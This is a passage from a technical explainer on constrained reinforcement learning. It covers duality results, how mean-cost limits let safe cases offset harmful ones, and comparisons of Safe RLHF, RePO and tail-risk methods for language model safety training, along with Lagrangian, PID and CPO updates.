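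The second advantage of mean limits is that a single multiplier on cost can give the exact value of the optimum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this even though the problem is not convex in the policy, and such results usually fail without convexity. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the maximum of E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) over all policies is an upper bound on the expected reward of any policy within the limit, because E[C] − d is zero or negative for such a policy. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds, over all λ, and the best expected reward that the limit allows.

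The table works this out for the cautious and fast policies with d = 25.

| Price, λ | Cautious policy: 10 + 25λ | Fast policy: 20 − 75λ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 11.25 | 16.25 | 16.25 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

The lowest bound is 12.5, which is what the 25% mixture earns, so the gap is zero. If the robot could not mix policies, it could earn at most 10 within the limit, and the gap would be 2.5.

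Paternain and colleagues' theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that satisfies the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). In the example, the cautious policy has 25 units to spare. Slater's condition also keeps the Lagrange multiplier bounded. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) argues that the optimal multiplier is at most the reward such a policy gives up, compared with the optimum, divided by its spare budget. In the example, this bound is 2.5/25 = 0.1, which equals the actual multiplier. Neural networks can only approximate an arbitrary policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that the gap becomes small as the approximation improves.

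The result can fail if the limit must hold in every environment within a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap. The gap disappears when the uncertain transition probability has only one possible value.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the Lagrange multipliers. But knowing the right multiplier is not always enough to find the right policy. At λ = 0.1, the cautious policy, the fast policy and every mixture of them score 12.5. An algorithm that only maximised this score could return the fast policy, which has a mean cost of four times the budget.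 The blog post makes the same objection to treating a constrained problem as an ordinary one with a combined reward.

Even so, limits on the tail lack much of this structure. Jung and colleagues argue for limiting a quantile instead, but they acknowledge that the standard formula for improving a policy from sampled episodes does not apply directly to a quantile, because it is not an expected sum of step costs.

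### Where costs add up and where they do not

For some costs, the mean is also the right quantity to limit. If an operator pays for the energy used in all episodes from one account, only the total matters, and cheaper episodes can offset an expensive one. The total is also predictable. Under the 25% mixture, the cost of a single episode has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 43. Over 1,000 independent episodes, the total has a mean of 25,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,400, which is less than 6% of the mean. Paternain and colleagues list electric grids, communication networks and finance among the uses of CMDPs, and many costs in these fields add up in this way.

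*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (Sun and Pappas, 2026) studies such a case. Two sensors share a radio channel and report on three changing sources, and a scheduler decides which sensor, if either, transmits at each moment. The aim is to minimise the harm from acting on outdated information while transmitting at most half the time in the long run. In the paper's numerical example, this budget fell between the transmission rates of the relevant deterministic schedules, so the best schedule had to randomise. That is acceptable here because a burst of transmissions followed by a quiet period uses the same resources as an even spread.

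The same kind of cost can require a different limit in another setting. Suppose the cautious and fast robot runs on a battery that holds 50 units and recharges fully between episodes. The fast policy needs 100 units, so the robot would stop halfway through one episode in four. The energy it saves in the other three does not help, because the battery cannot carry it over. The same applies to money if one loss is large enough to bankrupt a firm, because the firm would have no later episodes in which to recover it.

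Offsetting makes even less sense when the cost represents injury. If each episode is the treatment of a different patient and a cost of 100 means permanent harm, the 25% mixture harms one patient in four and still meets the limit, because averaging offsets that patient's harm against the safe treatment of the other three.

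## How safe starting situations offset dangerous ones in the average

In the treatment example, chance determined which patients were harmed, but often the patient's condition does. A policy may treat ordinary cases safely, harm most patients who have a rare complication, and still keep its mean cost over all patients within the limit. The same can happen with a robot that faces easy and hard hazard layouts, or a language model that receives harmless and dangerous requests.

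### The mean over starting situations

Let S be the starting situation and p(s) the probability of situation s. By the law of total expectation, the overall mean cost is the average of the mean costs in each situation, weighted by how common the situations are:

**E[C] = Σ p(s) × E[C | S = s].**

Suppose 90% of layouts are easy, with a cost of 5 in every episode, and 10% are hard, with a cost of 200 in every episode. The mean cost is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 24.5, which is within the budget of 25, even though every episode in a hard layout has a cost of eight times the budget. Each hard episode exceeds the budget by 175, but there are nine easy episodes for each hard one, and each of them falls 20 below the budget. Together they fall 180 below it, which is enough to offset the excess.

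The mean cost depends on the mix of situations as well as on the policy. If 11% of layouts were hard, the same policy would have a mean cost of 26.45, above the limit of 25. A designer could bring a policy within the limit by adding easy layouts, without changing what the robot does in the hard ones. The limit constrains cost least in rare situations. If only 1% of layouts were hard, and the task had no cap on cost, the cost of each hard episode could reach 2,005 before the mean exceeded 25.

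### Differences between situations and chance within them

The law of total variance divides the spread of costs into two parts:

**Var(C) = E[Var(C | S)] + Var(E[C | S]).**

The first term is the average variance, caused by chance, among repeated episodes from the same situation. The second is the variance of the mean cost across situations. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.9 × 19.5² + 0.1 × 175.5² ≈ 3,422, which gives a standard deviation of 58.5. If chance also made costs vary, with a standard deviation of 4 in easy layouts and 30 in hard ones, the first term would be about 104, or 3% of the total variance.

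The table compares this policy, without the added chance, with one that, in every layout, has a 10% chance of costing 200 and otherwise costs 5.

| Measure | Costs 200 in hard layouts only | 10% chance of 200 in every layout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Violation probability (d = 25) | 10% | 10% |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 200 | 200 |
| Variance within situations | 0 | 3,422 |
| Variance between situations | 3,422 | 0 |
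| Highest mean cost in any layout | 200 | 24.5 |

The two policies have the same overall distribution of costs, so an evaluator would have to run several episodes from each layout to tell them apart. If hard layouts cause the violations, an operator who can recognise those layouts can keep the robot out of them. This would not help if the violations happen by chance, because an operator could not predict them from the layout.

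Collecting more episodes does not remove the violations in hard layouts. The average cost of n independent episodes has a standard deviation of 58.5/√n, which is about 5.9 for 100 episodes and 0.6 for 10,000. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the mean, 24.5, but the next hard episode will still cost 200. Longer training could teach the robot a safer route through hard layouts, but the constraint gives it no reason to take that route if it earns less reward. The mean is already within the budget, so a Lagrangian method would be lowering the penalty weight on cost.

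### A limit for each situation

A stricter constraint applies the budget to each starting situation separately:

**E[C | S = s] ≤ d for every s.**

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) trains policies under a limit of this kind. Every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the limit on the overall mean, because an average of numbers that are each at most d is at most d. The reverse is false, and the policy with hard layouts is a counterexample. The method replaces the single multiplier λ with a separate one for each situation, λ(s), so the penalty on cost can be high in hard layouts and zero in easy ones. A neural network estimates these multipliers.

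Some situations are unsafe under any policy. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit an obstacle 30 metres ahead. No policy can satisfy a limit that covers this situation. Ma and colleagues therefore apply the limit only where some policy can meet it. During training, λ(s) keeps growing in the other situations, and they treat a very large value as a sign that the situation is infeasible. A policy can still meet a limit on the overall mean, but only because safe journeys offset the crashes.

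Ma and colleagues tested the method on a Safety Gym task that allowed at most 10% of steps to be unsafe. A standard Lagrangian method averaged 9.8% unsafe steps, but 47 of 100 test episodes exceeded the limit. When the limit applied to each situation separately, 8 episodes exceeded it, and the average return fell from 11.0 to 7.5. The average share of unsafe steps also fell, to 6.1%, so some of the improvement may come from greater caution overall.

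Ma and colleagues point out that limits on quantiles or other tail measures also combine safe and dangerous situations if they apply to all episodes together. The policy with hard layouts meets a 10% limit on violation probability even though it violates the budget in every hard layout. A limit on the mean cost in each situation doesn't control how much the cost varies by chance between episodes. The second policy in the table satisfies such a limit, with a mean of 24.5 in every layout, but a tenth of its episodes have a cost of 200.

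### Safe RLHF and the average over prompts

The same problem arises when developers fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The starting situation is a user's prompt, the policy is the language model, and an episode is usually one response. At each step the model adds a token, which is a word or part of one. A separate reward model, trained on people's comparisons of responses, scores the finished response.

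In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harm. Annotators ranked responses on each, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety data. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

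They first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a limit on the mean:

**maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,**

where both averages run over prompts and over the model's responses to them. The budget d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. *Safe RLHF* uses one Lagrange multiplier for all prompts and adjusts it according to a moving average of the cost scores.

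Negative costs make offsetting easier. Costs in the robot tasks are never negative, but the cost model's scores can be. One very safe response can score −20 and offset four harmful ones that score 5 each, so the average meets even a budget of zero. Markov's inequality applies only to non-negative costs, so it gives no bound on the share of harmful responses.

The method still reduced harm substantially. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, for three rounds, and the share of responses to their evaluation prompts that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.45%. Changes to the training prompts contributed to this drop alongside the constraint. From the second round, the researchers searched for prompts that produced harmful responses and added them to the training set, which gave dangerous prompts more weight in the mean. Limits on expected harm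 remain common, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the *Safe RLHF* formulation as the standard one for constrained RLHF.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test of the mean. They accept a trained model only if an upper confidence bound on its expected cost is within the limit. The bound is the average cost on a separate set of test prompts plus a margin proportional to σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the costs and m is the number of test responses. The test protects against a sample whose average cost is low by chance, but the margin shrinks as m grows. At 95% confidence, such a test would typically accept the policy with hard layouts after about 37,000 episodes, although the policy violates the budget in every hard layout.

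### Penalising each harmful response

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this offsetting "safety compensation". In its example, a model's response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its response to a second prompt has a cost of 5. The mean cost is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

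Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging:

**E[max(C, 0)].**

After rectification, the costs in the example are 0 and 5, and their mean is 2.5. Rectified costs cannot be negative, so their mean is zero only if every response with nonzero probability is safe. With a budget of zero, this mean equals the expected excess over the budget that Jiang and colleagues limit.

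RePO works as follows:

1. The language model responds to a batch of prompts, and the cost model divides the responses into safe and unsafe ones.
2. For safe responses, the update aims only to raise reward.
3. For unsafe responses, it aims to raise reward and lower cost, with a weight λ on cost.
4. The algorithm raises λ in proportion to the mean rectified cost, up to a fixed maximum. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, λ never falls.

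Peng and colleagues avoid the usual Lagrangian method because its theory relies on Slater's condition, which requires some policy to keep the cost strictly below the limit. Here the limit is zero, and no policy can have a mean rectified cost below zero.

Applying the same operation to the mean cost would not prevent offsetting. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) use a penalty proportional to max(E[C] − d, 0), which would be zero for the pair of responses with costs of −10 and 5. They acknowledge that their method enforces safety only in expectation, but argue that a strict limit on every response would make training brittle by focusing it on the worst one. RePO partly avoids this brittleness because it averages the excess over all responses. But it can guarantee that every response is safe only when the penalty reaches zero, which did not happen in Peng and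 colleagues' experiments.

They trained Alpaca-7B and the smaller Llama 3.2-3B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset released with *Safe RLHF*, and used the first reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. The comparison also included SACPO, another method that limits expected harm. For the table's first two columns of figures, the cost model scored one response to each test prompt. For the last column, GPT-4o judged responses to 518 prompts, 100 from the same test set and the rest from four other collections of safety prompts.

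| Model | Training | Mean cost | Unsafe, by cost model | Unsafe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
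| | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

With Safe RLHF, Llama 3.2-3B had a mean cost almost 7 points below the limit of zero, but nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe. RePO reduced the unsafe share on both models. It also raised average reward slightly from its starting value, whereas Safe RLHF lowered average reward.

RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than rectification, although Peng and colleagues treat their comparison as a test of rectification alone. On Llama 3.2-3B, RePO used a learning rate 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF and ended with a much lower mean cost. On Alpaca-7B the mean costs were closer, but Peng and colleagues used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released instead of training one for the comparison.

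Another of their experiments tests the mechanism more directly, using training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the mean limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. At the end of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under RePO. Once the mean was within the limit, Safe RLHF's constraint did little to reduce the remaining unsafe responses.

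None of these results show how much of the unsafe share is due to difficult prompts and how much is due to chance, because that would require several responses to each prompt. But the type of prompt clearly matters. For Alpaca-7B trained with Safe RLHF, GPT-4o judged 19% of responses unsafe on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, but 78% on prompts about physical safety, such as one that recommends holding soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque. The physical safety prompts were not part of the training data, and a limit on mean harm over one set of prompts gives no guarantee for another.

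### Limiting the tail of harm

Another approach constrains the distribution of costs instead of penalising individual responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) orders the costs of the new model and of a reference model, the version from before reinforcement learning, from lowest to highest and compares them quantile by quantile. Wherever the new model's cost is lower, the reduction counts towards a total that must reach a set level. Quantiles where its cost is higher count as zero.

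If every quantile has the same weight, large cost reductions among already harmless responses can satisfy this constraint. Chittepu and colleagues therefore also tested versions that give more weight to high-cost responses. One version uses the CVaR weights, which count only the worst share of responses.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and used a cost model to judge its responses to test prompts from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. The share of safe responses was 55% before reinforcement learning, 93% with Safe RLHF and 97% with CVaR weights. Equal weights gave 92%, and a version that concentrated on a single quantile gave 88%.

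The CVaR version had a higher mean cost than the Safe RLHF model, even though fewer of its responses were unsafe. This is stronger evidence against relying on the mean than the RePO results, where the safer model also had the lower mean. The CVaR version was somewhat less helpful, since the reward model more often gave the Safe RLHF model's responses the higher score.

The CVaR version had a small advantage over Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that neither model was trained on. GPT-4o-mini rated it less harmful on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

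This constraint still combines all prompts. If the limit covers the worst tenth of responses and one type of prompt makes up 1% of the total, responses to that type can be at most a tenth of those covered. The model could satisfy the limit by improving the other nine tenths while every response to the rare type remained harmful.

Other methods put the worst responses in the training objective instead of in a constraint. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) use the average reward over the worst fraction of responses. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that the simplest way to sample the worst 1% of responses discards the other 99%, and proposes generating low-reward responses more often during training.

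### When a learned model supplies the cost

A simulator counts the steps in hazards directly, so the cost is exact. The harm score of a response is only an estimate. In the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models correctly classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of test responses as safe or harmful. People also disagree about harm, and Dai and colleagues report 66.5% agreement between annotators on safety.

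Some errors are systematic. Pandit and colleagues found that the cost model from *Safe RLHF* reacts to words such as "dangerous" even in harmless responses. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the response advised calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model gave this response 0.80 on a scale where 1 is unsafe. They also argue that training on comparisons can push a harmless response into the unsafe range because the other response in the pair is even safer. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

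Random scoring errors largely cancel in a mean over thousands of responses, but a limit on each response depends on every individual score. Systematic errors do not cancel in either case. For example, a harmful response that avoids the usual keywords may receive a negative score, so it lowers the mean and RePO does not penalize it.

Errors in the cost model also make small unsafe shares hard to measure. Peng and colleagues report that 3.9% of responses from Alpaca-7B trained with RePO were unsafe, but this is below the 4.4% error rate of the first-round cost model that rated them. The same model supplied the training signal. On 100 prompts from the same test set, GPT-4o rated 6% of RePO's responses and 19% of Safe RLHF's as unsafe. Both shares are higher than the cost model's, though RePO still does better.

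Treating one response as an episode is also a simplification, and Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn conversations as a limitation. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead models a continuing sequence of exchanges. If an episode is a whole conversation and costs can be negative, safe responses can also offset harmful ones within it. Nine responses at −3 and one at 20 add up to −7, so the conversation would satisfy a limit of zero despite containing a harmful response. A limit on each conversation's total cost would prevent this only if negative scores counted as zero.

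## How training updates overlook the cost tail

Trained policies are rarely exactly optimal, so how often they exceed the budget also depends on how the training algorithm responds to cost. The most common algorithms for expected-cost limits average costs over a batch of episodes before adjusting the penalty on cost. A few very costly episodes therefore affect the penalty as much as many mildly costly ones.

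### One Lagrangian update

PPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. In the version from OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library for constrained reinforcement learning, one update works as follows:

1. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the reward and cost of every step.
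2. It averages the episode costs. Call the result C̄.
3. It moves the multiplier in proportion to the gap between C̄ and the budget, but never below zero: **λ ← max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d))**, where η is a small learning rate.
4. For each recorded step, it estimates two advantages. The reward advantage, A_R, is how much more future reward the chosen action brings than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The cost advantage, A_C, is the equivalent for cost.
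5. It makes actions with a high value of (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ) more likely and actions with a low value less likely.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain the division by 1 + λ in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. It prevents a large multiplier λ from causing excessively large changes to the policy, so that λ sets only the balance between reward and cost. At λ = 3, for example, cost has three quarters of the weight.

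Suppose that λ is 0.5, η is 0.01 and the budget is 25. A policy that costs 10 in every episode has a C̄ of 10, so λ falls by 0.01 × 15 to 0.35. The 90/10 policy also has a mean of 10. If one in ten episodes in the batch costs 100 and the rest cost nothing, λ again falls to 0.35. Tetteh and Fleming make the general point that distributions with equal means produce equal gaps, however different they are.

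The cost advantage also depends on an average, because the algorithm estimates it using a cost critic, a neural network trained to predict the mean future cost. The critic makes the same prediction for an action that always leads to a further cost of 10 as for one that leads to a cost of 100 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise.

SAC-Lagrangian has the same limitation. It builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience from earlier policies. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Algorithms* gives the objective for a close relative, DDPG-Lagrangian, as the predicted reward minus λ times the predicted cost. Each prediction is a single number, so it doesn't show how much the actual reward or cost could vary.

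### Comparing the gradients of three cost measures

The mean reflects disasters, because an episode that costs 1,000 adds a hundred times as much to it as one that costs 10. But it gives an unsafe step the same weight whether the episode's total cost is low or high. A limit on the tail works differently, as its gradient shows. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises a quantity fastest.

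Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, write the risk of a policy as E[h(C)], where the function h converts an episode's cost into a penalty. If h(C) = C, the risk is the mean cost. If h(C) is 1 when C exceeds d and 0 otherwise, it is the violation probability. The gradient of any such risk follows in three steps:

1. E[h(C)] is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its penalty.
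2. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm.
3. The logarithm of an episode's probability is a sum of terms for the starting state, the transitions and the actions. Only the action terms depend on the policy.

Therefore

**∇E[h(C)] = E[h(C) × G], where G = Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t).**

G is the direction that makes an episode's actions more likely. To lower the risk, training moves against G, weighting each episode by h(C). G averages zero across episodes, so the average update depends only on the differences between weights.

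The gradient of CVaR has the same form when costs vary continuously, but the weight is max(C − VaR, 0) / α. The table shows how much one more unsafe step adds to an episode's weight with a budget of 25, α = 0.1 and a VaR of 46, as in the ten-episode policy.

| Change in episode cost | Mean | Violation probability | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 to 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 to 201 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

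Raising an episode's cost from 24 to 25 changes the mean as much as raising it from 200 to 201. The violation probability changes only when an episode's cost crosses the budget. CVaR depends only on costs in the tail, and at α = 0.1 a one-unit increase there raises CVaR ten times as much as it raises the mean.

These weights lead to different improvements. The costs of the ten-episode policy are 0, 0, 0, 4, 8, 12, 20, 30, 46 and 110. The next table compares three ways to make it safer.

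| Change | Mean | Violation probability | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 0.3 | 110 |
| Cut episode 7 from 20 to 0 | 21 | 0.3 | 110 |
| Cut episode 8 from 30 to 25 | 22.5 | 0.2 | 110 |
| Cut episode 10 from 110 to 90 | 21 | 0.3 | 90 |

If all three changes reduced reward by the same amount, a Lagrangian method would rank the cuts to episodes 7 and 10 equally and the cut to episode 8 last. If the cut to episode 7 reduced reward slightly less than the others, the method would rank it first, even though it lowers neither the violation probability nor CVaR.

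The gradient of the mean cost is easier to estimate, however, because every episode with a nonzero cost contributes to it. An estimate of the violation probability's gradient is zero if no episode in the batch exceeds the budget, and an estimate for CVaR at 0.1 uses only a tenth of the episodes. Chemingui and colleagues warn that direct estimates of tail risk vary widely when violations are rare, and that the distribution shifts with each policy update.

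### Spent budget and distant costs

An action cannot change the cost that an episode has already incurred, so past costs cancel out in the gradient of the mean, and the cost critic needs to predict only future ones. But whether a single episode exceeds a limit also depends on its past cost. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, and a robot takes a shortcut that adds 10, with no further cost afterward. The episode would end at 15 if the robot had already taken 5 unsafe steps, but at 30, over the limit, if it had taken 20.

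Standard policies do not receive the cost accumulated so far in an episode as an input. Stooke and colleagues, for example, list the inputs to their simulated robots as lidar-like readings of nearby objects and internal readings such as joint positions and velocities, with no running total of cost. A policy that depends only on these readings takes a risky shortcut with the same probability whenever the readings are the same, so it cannot become more careful when the budget is nearly used up.

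*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) justifies restricting the search to policies of this kind by noting that, under mild conditions, the optimal policies of a CMDP include some that need no memory. This is true when the limit applies to the mean cost, but when it applies to each episode, a policy that ignores past cost can give up reward unnecessarily or go over budget.

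The policy network that Stooke and colleagues used has a memory, so it could in principle infer past cost from earlier readings. But A_R − λA_C measures only future reward and cost, so training does not reward the policy for slowing down as the episode's total cost approaches 25. Adding the spent budget to the state supplies the missing information, but the objective must also change.

Cost critics also discount future costs, whereas evaluation adds up each episode's costs without discounting. With γ = 0.99, the value Tetteh and Fleming used in their own algorithm, a cost 100 steps ahead has 37% of its full weight and a cost 300 steps ahead has 5%. If a turn leads the robot into a dense group of hazards 300 steps later, the turn's cost advantage is therefore small, although evaluation counts each unsafe step there in full.

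PPO-Lagrangian updates its multiplier, λ, without this discount. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* defines the input as the mean episode cost, and Stooke and colleagues also use undiscounted totals. Distant costs can therefore raise λ, but a higher λ increases the penalty on all costs, so distant costs still carry less weight than near ones.

Other algorithms discount the costs in the constraint. As *e-COP* (2024) notes, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) and several later methods do this for tasks that continue indefinitely. *TRC* (2023) writes CPO's limit on the discounted total as a per-step limit divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, so at γ = 0.99 the discounted limit is 2.5. The two limits agree if unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode. But 25 unsafe steps in a row add about 22 to the discounted total if they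 come at the start of the episode and about 0.001 if they come at the end.

### Batches without a disaster

An algorithm has to estimate the mean cost from the episodes it has just run. Suppose a policy has a disaster in 1% of its episodes. A batch of 20 episodes then contains no disaster with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%.

Suppose an ordinary episode costs 16 and a disaster, which occurs in 1% of episodes, costs 1,000. The true mean is 0.99 × 16 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 25.8, which is over the budget of 25. In the 82% of batches without a disaster, C̄ is 16 and λ falls by 9η. In a batch with one disaster, C̄ is 65.2 and λ rises by 40.2η. C̄ is correct on average, and the rises outweigh the falls in the long run. But disasters appear in only about one batch in five or six, and between them the algorithm repeatedly lowers the penalty on a policy whose true mean cost is over budget.

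A batch without a disaster also gives the policy update no examples of the actions that lead to one, so the update doesn't directly correct them. When a disaster does occur, the penalty weight λ rises for every state, including those where the robot was already safe. The robot may then give up reward in ordinary episodes without learning much about how to avoid the rare event.

Real batches can be smaller than 20. On PointGoal1, Eckel and colleagues used 10 episodes per training round for CPO and for a Lagrangian method that collects fresh data each round, but only one for SAC-Lagrangian. With the same 1% risk, 90% of the 10-episode rounds and 99% of the one-episode rounds would contain no disaster. However, SAC-Lagrangian stores past experience, so its critic can keep learning from a disaster for some time afterwards.

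A batch would need 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of including at least one disaster. In PointGoal1 that is 299,000 steps. Eckel and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, which would allow only 33 updates of this size, compared with 1,000 updates of 10 episodes each. Gao and colleagues also call the scarcity of extreme samples an obstacle, and their method replays such samples more often. Basing λ on CVaR would not solve the sampling problem, because CVaR at 0.1 in a batch of 20 is the average of just the two costliest episodes.

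### Oscillation and PID control

Even with an exact estimate of the mean, the multiplier responds late. The ordinary update adds up past gaps between the mean and d, so λ keeps rising while the mean is above d, even if the mean is already falling. By the time the mean returns to d, λ is at its peak and the penalty is too strong. The mean then drops below d, and λ falls until the mean exceeds d again. Stooke and colleagues observed such oscillations, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most Safety Gym environments.

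In an example of overshoot from Achiam and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe region. A Lagrangian method roughly met the cost limit until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th round of training. Cost then rose faster than the multiplier. Starting with a very high multiplier kept cost down in two simpler tasks but could also greatly reduce reward.

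In control theory, a rule that responds to the sum of past errors is called integral control. Stooke and colleagues add two terms to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

**λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).**

Here Δ is the current gap, C̄ − d. I is the running sum of these gaps and cannot fall below zero. D is the rise in mean cost since the last update, or zero if the mean has fallen. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D weight Δ, I and D respectively. When K_P and K_D are zero, the formula is essentially the ordinary update.

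Suppose the mean cost is 40, which is 15 over the budget of 25, and the gaps so far, including this one, add up to 115. With K_I = 0.01, the integral term gives a λ of 1.15. A proportional term with K_P = 0.25 adds 3.75, for a total of 4.9. If the next batch brings the mean back to 25, the proportional term falls to zero and λ returns to 1.15 at once. The derivative term responds to rising cost, so it can raise λ before the mean reaches the budget.

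In a task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations and kept the return high over a wide range of the integral gain K_I. Increasing K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but it reduced the return. In a related task, a high K_I made the multiplier swing between extremes. The later paper *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the ordinary and PID updates as special cases of a controller that also estimates disturbances, and reports less oscillation.

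The problem is harder for methods that use a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that using a neural network for the multipliers makes oscillation worse, partly because the network can penalise safe areas near hazards too heavily.

PID control steadies the mean cost but does not specifically target the worst episodes. All three of its terms depend on the mean cost C̄, so two policies with the same history of mean costs produce the same multiplier λ, even if their tails differ. A steadier mean can still prevent some violations, because an overshoot raises cost in many episodes at once. Ji and colleagues found that a PID method entered the range they call "Strongly Unsafe" less often.

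*Saute RL* (2022) compares a PID method with an ordinary Lagrangian method on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. During training, the PID method had a lower mean cost (13.7 versus 16.7) and a lower VaR at 0.1 (48 versus 51), but a higher VaR at 0.01 (83 versus 64). These figures show that a lower mean need not come with a lower far tail. They do not show that PID control makes the far tail worse, because the paper reports no significant difference in performance between the two methods overall.

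### What the guarantees cover

CPO avoids the delay in the multiplier by recalculating it from scratch at every update. Each update solves for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that have an estimated mean cost of at most d and lie within a trust region of size δ. The trust region limits how much the new policy's choice of actions can differ from the current policy's.

Both estimates come from episodes of the current policy, so they become less accurate as the new policy moves away from it. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error:

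**E[C] after the update ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².**

In this bound, C is the discounted total cost, and ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. Tangri and Calliess describe CPO as bounding the "worst-case constraint violation" at each update. This worst case is the largest error in the mean cost that a step within the trust region could cause, not the episode with the highest cost. Even if that error were zero, the bound would allow the 90/10 policy.

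The bound is also loose for the mean. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the added term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches about 0.07.

Practical versions of CPO also simplify the exact problem by treating reward and cost as linear in the policy's parameters. They then shorten the step if sampled data indicate that it would break the limit. If the simplified problem has no solution, CPO makes an update that only reduces cost. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues also added to the cost a prediction of how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state soon, which almost completely offset the approximation errors.

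CPO kept mean cost very close to the limit on its two simplest test tasks. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues found that CPO performed poorly compared with Lagrangian methods.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* provides a stronger guarantee that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within d throughout learning. Its algorithm learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and keeps several sampled versions of it. It accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is below d by a set margin in every version. The proof requires a limit on how wrong the initial model can be and at least one policy that is safe under every environment within that limit.

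The researchers tested a version of the algorithm on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around an obstacle. After initial training on recorded drives, this version improved the car's reward while staying within the cost limit. Another version, which applied the limit only to the average prediction, incurred higher costs.

This approach protects against errors in the model but not against chance variation between episodes. The paper keeps the classical expected-cost formulation and leaves limits on individual states to future work.

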